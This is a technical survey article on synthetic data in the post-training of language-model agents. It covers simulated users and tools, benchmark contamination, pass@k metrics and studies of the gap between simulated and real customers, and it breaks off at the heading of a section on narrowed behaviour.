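# Synthetic data in the post-training of language-model agents: benchmark contamination, narrowed behaviour and overfitting

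## Synthetic data in the training of language-model agents

Synthetic data is training material that a model or program wrote or simulated, rather than material collected from people's use of a system. Developers rely on it heavily to train agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by operating other software. An airline-booking agent, for instance, may practise with invented customers and reservations and imitate a stronger model's solutions. Agents trained this way have improved considerably on public tests. Synthetic data can also cause four known problems. It can differ from the tasks and users that the agent will meet in real use (distribution drift). It can reduce the variety of what the agent does (distribution narrowing). It can contain test items or equivalent material (contamination). Even when it contains no test items, it can resemble a test closely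 enough to raise the agent's score without a matching gain in ability.

### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A language model on its own only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts to the feedback. A model becomes an agent through a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task ends.

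The model acts by writing a tool call, a structured line of text that names a function and fills in its arguments, such as `find_flights(date="13 May")`. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, write it as

τ = (x, s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T, s_T)

where x is the user's request and s₀ the state of the environment at the start (the contents of a booking database, say). Each a is an action, either a message or a tool call, each o is what came back, and s_T is the final state. Agents learn from trajectories, and most tests of agents score either the final state or something the agent left in it.

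### The three stages of post-training

A new model first learns to predict text by training on a very large, general collection of it. Post-training is all the training that follows. For agents, the three main stages are supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which use quite different data.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model complete examples and adjusts it to make each word in them more probable. For an agent, the examples are trajectories, so someone or something must already have done the task well. Usually a teacher model has done it, meaning a model whose outputs are used to train another.

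Preference training needs several answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. People supply some of these judgements, and a reward model trained to predict them supplies the rest. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA on two of its open models, describes a version in which a reward model compares each response with a fixed response from another open model, Gemma 4 31B. NVIDIA uses this method mainly to improve chat.

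Reinforcement learning needs tasks but no solutions. The model attempts each task many times (16 in NVIDIA's main run), a verifier scores every attempt, and the update makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. The verifier can be a set of software tests, a program that inspects a database, or another language model with a marking scheme. Wang and colleagues favour this stage because fine-tuning teaches a model from situations another model encountered, while reinforcement learning exposes it to the consequences of its own errors. However, the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. If the model always solves a task, or never does, its attempts all score the same and it learns nothing from comparing them.

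In practice, the stages overlap. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning with verifiers and with preference judgements together, then added a distillation stage in which specialised teacher models rate every token (roughly, every word) of the student model's own attempts. The student can therefore pick up a teacher's habits without copying any of the teacher's trajectories.

### Why developers synthesise the data

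The web supplied text for the initial training, but nobody had posted millions of records of people working through booking systems and company databases, call by call. Paying people to produce such records at scale is expensive, and Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for the turn to synthetic data.

Many real records exist, but organisations hold them privately. NVIDIA's *Data for Agents* (2026) argues that the most useful data often belongs to companies that cannot or will not publish it, because it contains customers' details or trade secrets. NVIDIA releases synthetic datasets and so has an interest in this argument, but it is hard to dispute that an airline cannot hand over its complaint logs. The article concedes that synthetic data still needs grounding in real sources, documentation of its origin and human review.

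Reinforcement learning also requires a very large number of interactions. A typical academic run might use 15,000 tasks, attempt each 16 times, and go through the whole set twice. That is about 480,000 attempts and, at 13 exchanges per attempt, more than six million exchanges with users and tools. No live service would allow this much traffic, and no real customer would answer the same question 16 times. Live services also change from hour to hour. If an identical tool call returns different results in two attempts, the same action looks good in one and bad in the other, which adds noise to the training signal.

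### One pipeline, step by step

The figures in that estimate come from SynthAgent, a pipeline that *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail from start to finish. It produced 15,096 synthetic tasks with an average of 4.1 tools each.

First, a teacher model, the open Qwen3-235B, writes the tools and tasks. It receives a short description of a person from a public persona collection, for example a senior engineer with a database fault. It works out how that person would do the job, invents a small set of tools for it, and adds a prohibition, such as a ban on rebooting during the repair. In one published example, the job is a weekly newsletter for an elderly resident, the tools include a voice transcriber and a quotation finder, and the agent must not transcribe a recording without confirming that it lasts 90 seconds or less.

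A task in this form would be too easy because the instruction spells out the steps, so all attempts would look much alike and score about the same. A model therefore rewrites the instruction to be vague (for example, "the checkout service is failing again, please fix it") and moves the decisive details into a private note. Only the simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, sees the note, so the agent has to ask the user for those details.

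A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, simulates both the user and the tools, which have no code behind them. It writes a plausible reply to each tool call. To keep replies consistent, the simulator keeps a list of earlier calls and answers for each task, about 30 entries on average, and reuses an old answer when an equivalent call comes in. When Lyu and colleagues used the much larger Qwen3-235B as the simulator, the trained agent did no better. They take this to mean that simulating tools is simple. It might also mean that both simulators differ from real services in the same ways, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

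Next the teacher attempts each task four times. A language model compares these attempts with the planned steps and extracts a marking scheme: the subgoals a good attempt reaches, the questions it must ask the user, and the things it must not do. The pipeline discards a task if the teacher left too much of the plan undone, because the task is probably faulty.

The student, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, trains only after this. It makes 16 attempts at each task, and Qwen3-30B scores them against the marking scheme. An attempt that breaks a prohibition scores zero, and any other attempt scores the average of the share of subgoals reached and the share of required questions asked. Lyu and colleagues also mixed in about 4,000 mathematics and search problems. They used no fine-tuning stage, so the student never imitates the teacher's four attempts.

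That last point is specific to SynthAgent. In many pipelines the teacher's successful trajectories are the training data, so more depends on the filter. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on a larger NVIDIA model, describes a filter for coding trajectories that checks for attempts that end without a valid submission, repeat editing and testing without progress, consist mostly of reading files with little editing, leave debugging code behind, or never run the tests.

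In SynthAgent, the task writer, the user, the tools, the judge and the student are all Qwen3 models. If Qwen3 models tend to phrase requests or order the steps of a task in a particular way, the pipeline includes no other model or person to offset that tendency.

### An invented record

The record below, for an airline agent, is made up. The right-hand column marks where each of the four risks can enter.

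| Part of the record | Content | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A customer wants to fly to Denver a day later. A private note for the simulated customer adds the booking number K7Q2 and a limit of $60 extra. | Contamination |
| Tools and policy | Two functions, `find_flights` and `change_flight`. Rule: before any change, state the fare difference and obtain consent. | Fitting to a benchmark |
| First tool call | `find_flights(booking="K7Q2", date="13 May")` returns flight BD118, $45 more. | Drift |
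| Consent | The agent states the $45 difference and the simulated customer agrees at once. | Drift |
| Second tool call | `change_flight(booking="K7Q2", flight="BD118")` returns a confirmation. | Drift |
| Check and filter | Booking K7Q2 is now on BD118, so the attempt counts as a success and the record joins the training set. | Narrowing |

Contamination enters through the task. The teacher's training data may have included a public airline test, or the developer may have given the teacher test items to vary. The traveller to Denver could then be a customer from the test under a new name. Such a task is a semantic duplicate, which is worded differently from the test item but has the same solution.

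The tools and policy in synthetic data can match a test's format even if none of the test's customers appear in the data. The function names, the style of the rules and the final check might all be the same, and an agent trained on thousands of such records becomes proficient in that one format.

Synthetic data drifts from real conditions wherever a simulator stands in for people or software. A simulated airline customer may know the booking number and agree immediately, and the simulated airline system may respond on the first try. Real customers forget things and change their minds, and real systems time out.

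Narrowing depends mostly on which models generate the attempts and which attempts the filter keeps. Another agent might reasonably have asked about the time of day before searching, or offered a cheaper afternoon flight. If a single teacher generates all the attempts and the filter selects for its usual approach, the training set will contain only one of several valid ways to do the job.

### The benchmarks

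Five public tests recur in the research on these risks.

τ-bench tests customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written policy. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this check: an agent can act without the customer's consent, in breach of the policy, and still pass. The flight change above has the same weakness, since skipping the consent step leaves the database exactly as it should be. A successor, τ²-bench, adds telephone-support tasks in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, the customer can call tools too.

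The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model writes correct tool calls. It parses the calls into a syntax tree to compare their structure instead of their raw text. For multi-turn conversations, it compares the state of the system after each turn with the correct state. Version 3 had 4,951 items, 1,000 of them multi-turn, according to *LoopTool* (2025).

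*SWE-bench* (2023) tests software repair with 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The agent reads a bug report and edits the code. Under the scoring rule given in *SERA* (2026), the tests that used to fail must now pass, and no test that used to pass may break. SWE-bench Verified is a subset in which human annotators confirmed that each task is solvable and its tests are sound.

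Terminal-Bench tests how well agents do command-line work, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a server. Version 2.0 has 89 hand-made tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a sealed software environment, a reference solution and a set of tests that decide success. Versions 3.0 and 4.0 followed in July and August 2026. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) records that version 4.0 dropped eight tasks and repaired nineteen. Scores should therefore be reported with the version number.

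DeepSWE also tests software engineering, but its makers, the company Datacurve, wrote the 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the 91 projects concerned. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, notes that this limits contamination. Hand-written verifiers check what the program does and leave the agent free in how it gets there. (A coding agent from 2025 has the same name.)

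Because an agent behaves differently from one attempt to the next, a score also needs a rule for repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Yao and colleagues added a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

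pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. With four successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 50%, pass@2 is about 79% and pass^2 about 21%. The spread can be wide in practice. In 2024 GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% on the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was roughly 25%. Pass@k is the more useful measure for narrowing, because a model can become more dependable at the tasks it already solves while the range of tasks it can ever solve stays put or shrinks.

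### How common the data is, and what it has gained

According to Lyu and colleagues' reading of the developers' technical reports, synthetic data is central to the reinforcement learning used to train Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 as agents. They add that none of the developers released the data or explained in detail how they made it. All five are Chinese families of open-weight models, so these reports don't show what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI do.

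NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives more detail. It lists about 370,000 command-line conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2, another developer's model, carried out the tasks. Its customer-service-style data comes from a six-stage pipeline that simulates both the user and the environment. Its software-repair data pairs real bug reports with solutions written by two teacher models. "Synthetic" data can therefore range from interactions in a simulated environment to real problems with model-written solutions.

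SynthAgent offers one of the cleaner comparisons of gains, because Lyu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom | τ²-bench retail | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
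| Synthetic tool tasks, no hidden details | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| Full SynthAgent | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Synthetic tool tasks added almost nothing over mathematics and search. Nearly all of the benefit appeared once the agent had to question a simulated user, and it was largest on τ²-bench, where the test consists of questioning a simulated user. On BFCL, the full recipe beat the version without hidden details by only 3.5 points. This pattern is consistent with a real improvement in asking for missing information, but also with an agent that had learned to deal with language models playing customers, and the table cannot distinguish between the two. Lyu and colleagues call these tests real-world tasks, which overstates how realistic they are.

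The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 46.3% over the seven τ²-bench and BFCL subsets, up from 30.6%. The larger Qwen3-32B averaged 36.0% and the teacher 49.7%. Lyu and colleagues claim in the preprint's abstract that small models outperform larger ones, but in the conference version they claim only performance comparable to some larger models in certain domains.

Other groups report similar gains. Wang and colleagues had one model study a 4-billion-parameter agent's failures and write new tasks that target them, and the agent's pass@1 on τ²-bench retail rose from 66.4% to 74.9%. Their main reward checks the final database and the information given to the customer, the same two things τ-bench scores. In software, *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes 45,320 runnable environments across 12,800 code repositories. A team of model-driven agents built the environments, which were then filtered to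 about 10,000. After fine-tuning on this data, models with 32 and 72 billion parameters reached 62.4% and 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and performance was still improving as the amount of data grew.

NVIDIA's evidence on the tasks written from scratch is more limited. In a controlled comparison for Nemotron 3.5 Super, an extra round of software training before post-training raised pass@1 on DeepSWE from 6.4% to 10.4%, and the SWE-bench Verified score in one harness from 48.4% to 61.8%. The extra training material combined agent trajectories with real repositories, commit histories and build logs, so neither gain can be attributed entirely to the synthetic data.

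*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also describes, with unusual openness, training aimed at a specific benchmark. For financial work, NVIDIA built an environment around the abilities that the Vals.ai Finance Agent benchmark measures, compared its synthetic questions with the benchmark's list of categories, and generated more where it found gaps. It drew the questions from company filings and gave the agent the same tools in training as in evaluation. This keeps the model from failing because the format is unfamiliar, but it also makes a higher score on that benchmark weaker evidence of general skill at financial work than the same score from a model whose developers had never looked at the list.

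## How simulated users and tools differ from real ones

A little notation makes distribution drift, the gap between training and real use, exact. Let u be a type of user (or a type of tool behaviour) and s(a, u) the success rate of agent a with that type. If q(u) is the share of type u in training, then training searches for the agent with the highest

S_q(a) = Σ q(u) · s(a, u)

If p(u) is the share of type u in real use, the success rate that matters is

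S_p(a) = Σ p(u) · s(a, u)

If a type of user makes up a share ε of training, serving those users badly can lower S_q by at most ε. If that type is common in real use, a high S_q is therefore weak evidence of a high S_p.

Suppose that customers are either forthcoming or terse. The simulator plays forthcoming customers 95% of the time, but real customers split evenly. Two possible agents have these success rates, all of them invented:

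| | Forthcoming | Terse | Training average (95/5) | Real average (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 30% | 87.0% | 60.0% |
| Agent B | 84% | 70% | 83.3% | 77.0% |

Training favours agent A, because its 40-point deficit with terse customers lowers its training average by only two points. The training score overstates A's real success rate by 27 points, and the success rate with real customers is 17 points lower than it would be with agent B. The overstatement can occur without this loss. If agent B did not exist and no other agent could exceed 60% with real customers, the 87% training score would still be misleading, but training would have done no damage.

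### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the overstatement directly. They paid 451 people to play the customers that τ-bench normally simulates, with three people for each of the 165 tasks, and surveyed them afterwards. Thirty-one language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2 and the automatic check stayed the same, so only the customer varied.

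GPT-4o is a typical example of how the simulators differed from people:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change strategy or propose an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also disclose information earlier than real ones. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages when playing the customer, while people used 32% of theirs. In one retail task, a participant returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode only when the agent asked, could not identify the order, and took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences and finished in three turns.

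Some simulated users sound less certain than real people, and others sound more certain. GPT-4o hedges twice as often as people do, even when its instructions are clear. UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate users, uses expressions of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

Simulated users also push back less. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, a human participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and suggested a booking to start with. The evidence for this is weaker than the rest, because Zhou and colleagues counted words across all messages, including those that didn't follow a mistake by the agent.

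The study scores each simulator's overall similarity to people on an index from 0 to 100. If a behaviour has rate M in the simulator and H among people, its similarity is 100 × 2·min(M, H)/(M + H). GPT-4o's short messages score about 7 by this formula. The index averages the scores for four groups of behaviours with those for how closely task success and survey ratings match. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, while separate groups of participants scored 92.7 against each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same as GPT-5.1.

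These differences affect the agent's score. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. It did worse with the four models built to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following complicated role instructions. So a simulator can also make a task too hard for reasons unrelated to real customers, and a success rate that matches the one with people isn't enough to show that a simulator is realistic.

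Simulators sometimes also grade the agent. On the same survey, GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than participants did for the agent's human-likeness (by 1.11 points on a three-point scale) and for willingness to use it again (by 0.83 points on a five-point scale). It rated task success slightly lower than they did.

τ-bench's automatic check matched people's judgements poorly as well. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. A customer may not notice a wrong entry in a database, so the check could be right in some of these cases. But SENTINEL and other training methods use this kind of check as a reward, and it takes no account of how the conversation went for the customer.

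The participants were crowd workers in the United States playing assigned roles, and people with a real flight to change may behave differently. The final dataset also contains only transcripts in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly. This screening may have removed some of the vaguest and least cooperative customers, in which case the true gap is wider.

### Errors in both directions

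Larger errors can cancel out in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks by running the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as the customer and taking three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five. The average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks is therefore 50% by construction.

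The agent's overall success rate with participants in the United States was 45.2%, which looks close to its rate with the simulator, but the gaps were larger when tasks were grouped by simulator success rate. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average absolute gap across the six levels of simulator success was 15.1 percentage points.

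Some of the discrepancy on the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so agents would have scored higher on a few tasks in the bottom group in another round of simulation too. The sample is also small, with three tasks per level.

The choice of simulator also mattered. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This nearly nine-point range is about as large as the gain that SENTINEL's training produced on τ²-bench's retail tasks, so comparing two agents' scores means little if each agent was tested with a different simulated customer.

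The simulator matched some groups of speakers less closely than others. Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). This difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of SAE speakers and 33.4% of AAVE speakers, though the AAVE figure comes from only 22 people.

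In the 18–34 age group, the simulator's gap was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences in success between the countries were not statistically significant.

Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged that the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated ones but only 24.5% of the human ones. The human conversations usually failed because the user had misunderstood something or complied only in part. An agent trained on simulated failures would therefore get more practice at carrying out instructions than at noticing that a customer has misread a question.

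### Training with one kind of user and testing with another

Both studies tested finished agents, so they are relevant to the 27-point overstatement in the invented example but not to the 17-point loss. To show that training on simulated users harms real use, researchers would have to train two agents identically except for their users, then test both with people. Testing them with an unfamiliar simulator is cheaper but only approximates a test with people.

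Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, used that approximation. They took a cooperative simulated user and replaced each sentence of its replies, with a fixed probability, by a marker meaning that the sentence was inaudible. The user's goals and knowledge stayed the same, but the agent received less of what the user said. They trained small Qwen3.5 models with full or masked replies and tested every model under both conditions, on τ²-bench retail and on ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction booking tasks. These are the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

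| Users in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

The model trained with full replies from simulated users loses 12.7 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 on ToolWOZ when replies are incomplete. The untrained model loses 14.7 and 8.3 points respectively, so the training does not appear to be the main cause. Training with full replies improved success even when replies were incomplete, and training with incomplete replies did no better. The test score with full replies was a misleading guide to performance with incomplete ones, but these results give no sign that the same method could have produced a better agent.

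Prompting the agent to ask questions five times as often after a masked reply didn't solve the problem either, changing ToolWOZ success by between −1.2 and +1.9 points. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to recognise which requirement of the task is still open. Their masking is an unusual difficulty, though, because a marker shows the agent that something is missing, while a real customer who forgets to mention a price limit gives no such sign. The τ²-bench results also come from only 34 test tasks.

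Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chat assistants without tools on conversations with simulated users, then tested them with real people. One simulator was Qwen2.5-14B prompted to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The initial assistant, the judges that supplied its reward and the training algorithm were the same for both. In the test, 283 people worked on blog posts, stories or personal statements with two anonymous assistants side by side.

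People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time. Training with the unrealistic role-playing simulator therefore did not make the assistant worse, but it also did not produce the improvement that the fine-tuned simulator did.

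Role-play training raised the assistant's score with its own simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, which gave no sign that it would do worse with a different one. With the fine-tuned simulator, the same assistant scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Suh and colleagues' explanation is that each user reply determines the situation the assistant faces next, so handling an unfamiliar reply badly soon leads to even less familiar situations. Consistent with this, the gap widened as conversations got longer in a related comparison, which used a role-player that started from real opening messages.

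It is unclear how much of this applies to tool agents. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests, the choice of simulator made the largest difference in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics or coding. An agent changing a flight must reach a correct outcome, as in mathematics, but it also needs details from the customer.

The simulator used in training may affect how well an interactive agent performs with unfamiliar simulators. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter user simulator on human conversations, people's own reports of what they were thinking, and 13 awkward behaviours such as adding requirements late. They then trained agents with either this simulator or GPT-5.5 playing the user. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher than the GPT-5.5-trained agent with each of nine simulators that neither had encountered,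 averaging 29.5 against 26.1.

Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents with people. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds on τ-bench 63.6% of the time when people play the customer and 82.4–84.4% when leading commercial models do. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If the two figures are the same measurement, part of the gap comes from the change of agent.

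In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), Chopra, Ghate and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the ideal one. They used a language model to write and repeatedly revise a program that generates personas for simulated users. They scored the program on how closely the resulting conversations resembled real ones and how much of the range of human behaviour those conversations covered. They fine-tuned one Gemma-4-31B agent on successful conversations with the ordinary τ²-bench simulator, and another on the same amount of data from a mixture that included the new personas. Thirty-six people then held 239 conversations with the two agents.

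The agent trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other 29.5%. The 23% boost reported in the abstract is relative; the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. If the conversations were split evenly, the standard error of that difference is about six points, so chance could easily explain it. The fall in unwanted actions, from 18.6% to 10.2%, is somewhat stronger evidence. A language model gave the participants suggestions during the conversation, so their behaviour was not entirely spontaneous.

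### What simulated tools leave out

Heavy traffic is one reason to avoid live services in training. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also lists access keys and interfaces that change or disappear. *GTM* (2025), which describes a single model that can simulate many tools, adds that simulation spares developers from debugging network problems. But an agent trained on a simulated service without network problems doesn't learn to deal with them during that training.

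SynthTools shows how simulated tools come to be more predictable than real ones. A language model starts from a field such as finance, divides it into areas of work and tasks, and writes specifications for the tools each task needs. When an agent calls a tool, ordinary code checks the names and types of the arguments. A language model then checks the remaining rules, such as that an end date must not precede the start date, and writes a reply that fits the stored state. Errors result from a bad call or from a state such as a fully booked flight, whereas live services can also time out, or complete half an operation and report success.

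The simulator was right in 97% of 698 checked replies from its own tools. It also matched 151 of 161 results from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs. These figures measure how well the simulator follows a specification, not how closely the specification resembles a live service.

Filtering makes the simulated environment even more predictable. Castellani and colleagues generated 85,447 tools and kept the 73,883 that a language model could simulate reliably. This is sensible, but it favours tools whose behaviour can be fully predicted from their documentation.

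The pipeline ensures that all 79,925 tasks can be solved by building each one a step at a time and adding a step only after an agent has completed the previous one in the simulator. Every tool-call argument must appear in the task or in an earlier result. In one published example, the request to process a return for a defective screen includes the policy code, the sales-tax rate, the payment transaction number and the accounting code for the refund, which few real requests would all include.

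Training on this data still raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score from 76.1% to 81.3% on API-Bank, a set of runnable versions of common services, and from 43.2% to 53.8% on the Live part of BFCL. Castellani and colleagues describe BFCL Live as a test against working services and take the gains as evidence of transfer to real ones. But BFCL mostly checks the structure of calls, so the results are good evidence that the model writes better calls and much weaker evidence that it can handle a malfunctioning service. The comparison is also with a model that had no such training, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by training on simulated services instead of real ones.

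Direct comparisons of simulated and live tools are less common. *MCP-Persona* (2026) used 50 recorded interactions with the workplace software Lark, half of them failures, and restored the simulator to the real service's state before each call. A simulator built only from documentation returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes and formats. This difference matters because an agent often has only the error message to work out what to try next. Exploring the live tools' behaviour before building the simulator roughly tripled the textual similarity between its replies and the real ones.

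Some experiments cannot detect this kind of drift. *PhGPO* (2026), which trains agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, uses the same language model to simulate the tools in both training and testing. An agent that had learned the simulator's habits would therefore score well in both.

Tool errors are common in more realistic environments. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports 24,510 error messages among 177,700 tool results (13.8%) from agents running on nine public benchmarks with production-style tools. The rate may differ in real deployments. Some errors produce no message, and an agent that has only seen accurate results has had no reason to check for them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that earlier work found agents catch these silent errors less often than explicit ones.

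A failure may also mean that the agent should give up on its current approach, or on the task. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates cases where the agent should keep to its original path, cases where it should switch to another tool, and cases where no path will work. For example, if the agent's account lacks permission to issue refunds, no sequence of calls will produce one, and the agent should tell the customer or pass the case on. A training set of only solvable tasks has no examples of this and always rewards persistence. No one seems to have measured yet, in a controlled experiment, how much harm that does.

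### Repairs and their measured effects

The easiest fix is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person, but the results are inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on those tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the gap for some of the groups that the simulator fit worst.

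Fitting personas to real conversations makes simulated users more realistic than writing the personas by hand. Chopra and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people from simulators by features such as message length and politeness. On τ²-bench retail, the classifier gave the default simulator an average 11% probability of being human, compared with 29% for personas from a single prompt and 78% for personas evolved to fit real conversations. Human readers judged 80.4% of the evolved users to be people, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of the default simulator's users.

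Another approach is to make simulated users deliberately difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), by Shim, Song and colleagues, describes simulated users who request unavailable services, digress, lose patience or send incomplete messages, but still give the agent everything it needs to finish the task. Leading agents did significantly worse with these users. This makes them useful for testing, but doesn't show that training on them helps.

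Bao and colleagues found that changing the training method can also help. In standard reinforcement learning of this kind, every turn in an attempt receives the same credit, so a well-chosen question gets no more credit than a pointless repeated search. Under their method, STAGPO, the agent writes a hidden note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Training then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, and gives more credit to those that led to better results.

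On ToolWOZ, STAGPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 74.8% to 81.5% when 40% of the sentences in users' replies were masked during training. It reached 80.8% when trained only with full replies, so nearly all of this model's gain came from better allocation of credit and very little from training with difficult users. Masking helped the 2-billion-parameter model more, which reached 76.8% with it and 72.9% without. The 4-billion-parameter results come from single training runs.

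The equivalent repair for tools is to inject errors. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly replaced tool results with a message that the tool was unavailable. A 3-billion-parameter model's test performance held fairly steady at failure rates up to 5%. At 10%, learning became slower and less stable because the agent completed too few attempts to earn a useful reward. The experiment shows how much disruption training can tolerate, but not whether the agent became better at handling failures. The error rate in the *Agent-Reflex* logs, 13.8%, is above the 10% that caused problems here, although a larger model or more informative error messages might change the result.

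The content of the errors matters as well as their frequency. *Agent-Reflex* takes its injected failures from logged ones, sorts them into eight families and balances the families so that the agent sees enough of the rare ones. In the notation used earlier, this deliberately sets q(u) above p(u) for rare failures, which makes sense if those failures have serious consequences. *PALADIN* (2025) instead cuts off recorded attempts at the point of failure and has GPT-5 write the recovery. This gives the agent an example of what to do next, but the example shows only how one model would recover.

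Real logs address drift most directly, and a more capable simulator does not replace them. Suh and colleagues tried larger and newer role-playing models as simulators, but the trained assistants did not improve significantly. But when they fine-tuned the simulator on real messages, increasing its size from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the resulting assistant's win rate over the untrained one on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%.

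Unlike WildChat, an airline's complaint logs are not public. The persona method of Chopra and colleagues could partly solve this problem. It reduces each real conversation to 19 numbers, such as the average message length and the rate of clarifying questions, and uses simulated transcripts to revise the program. A company could compute such numbers internally and share them without sharing any text. Statistics about small groups can still reveal something about individuals, so the privacy of this arrangement would need to be tested separately.

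## How synthetic data reduces the variety of a model's behaviour

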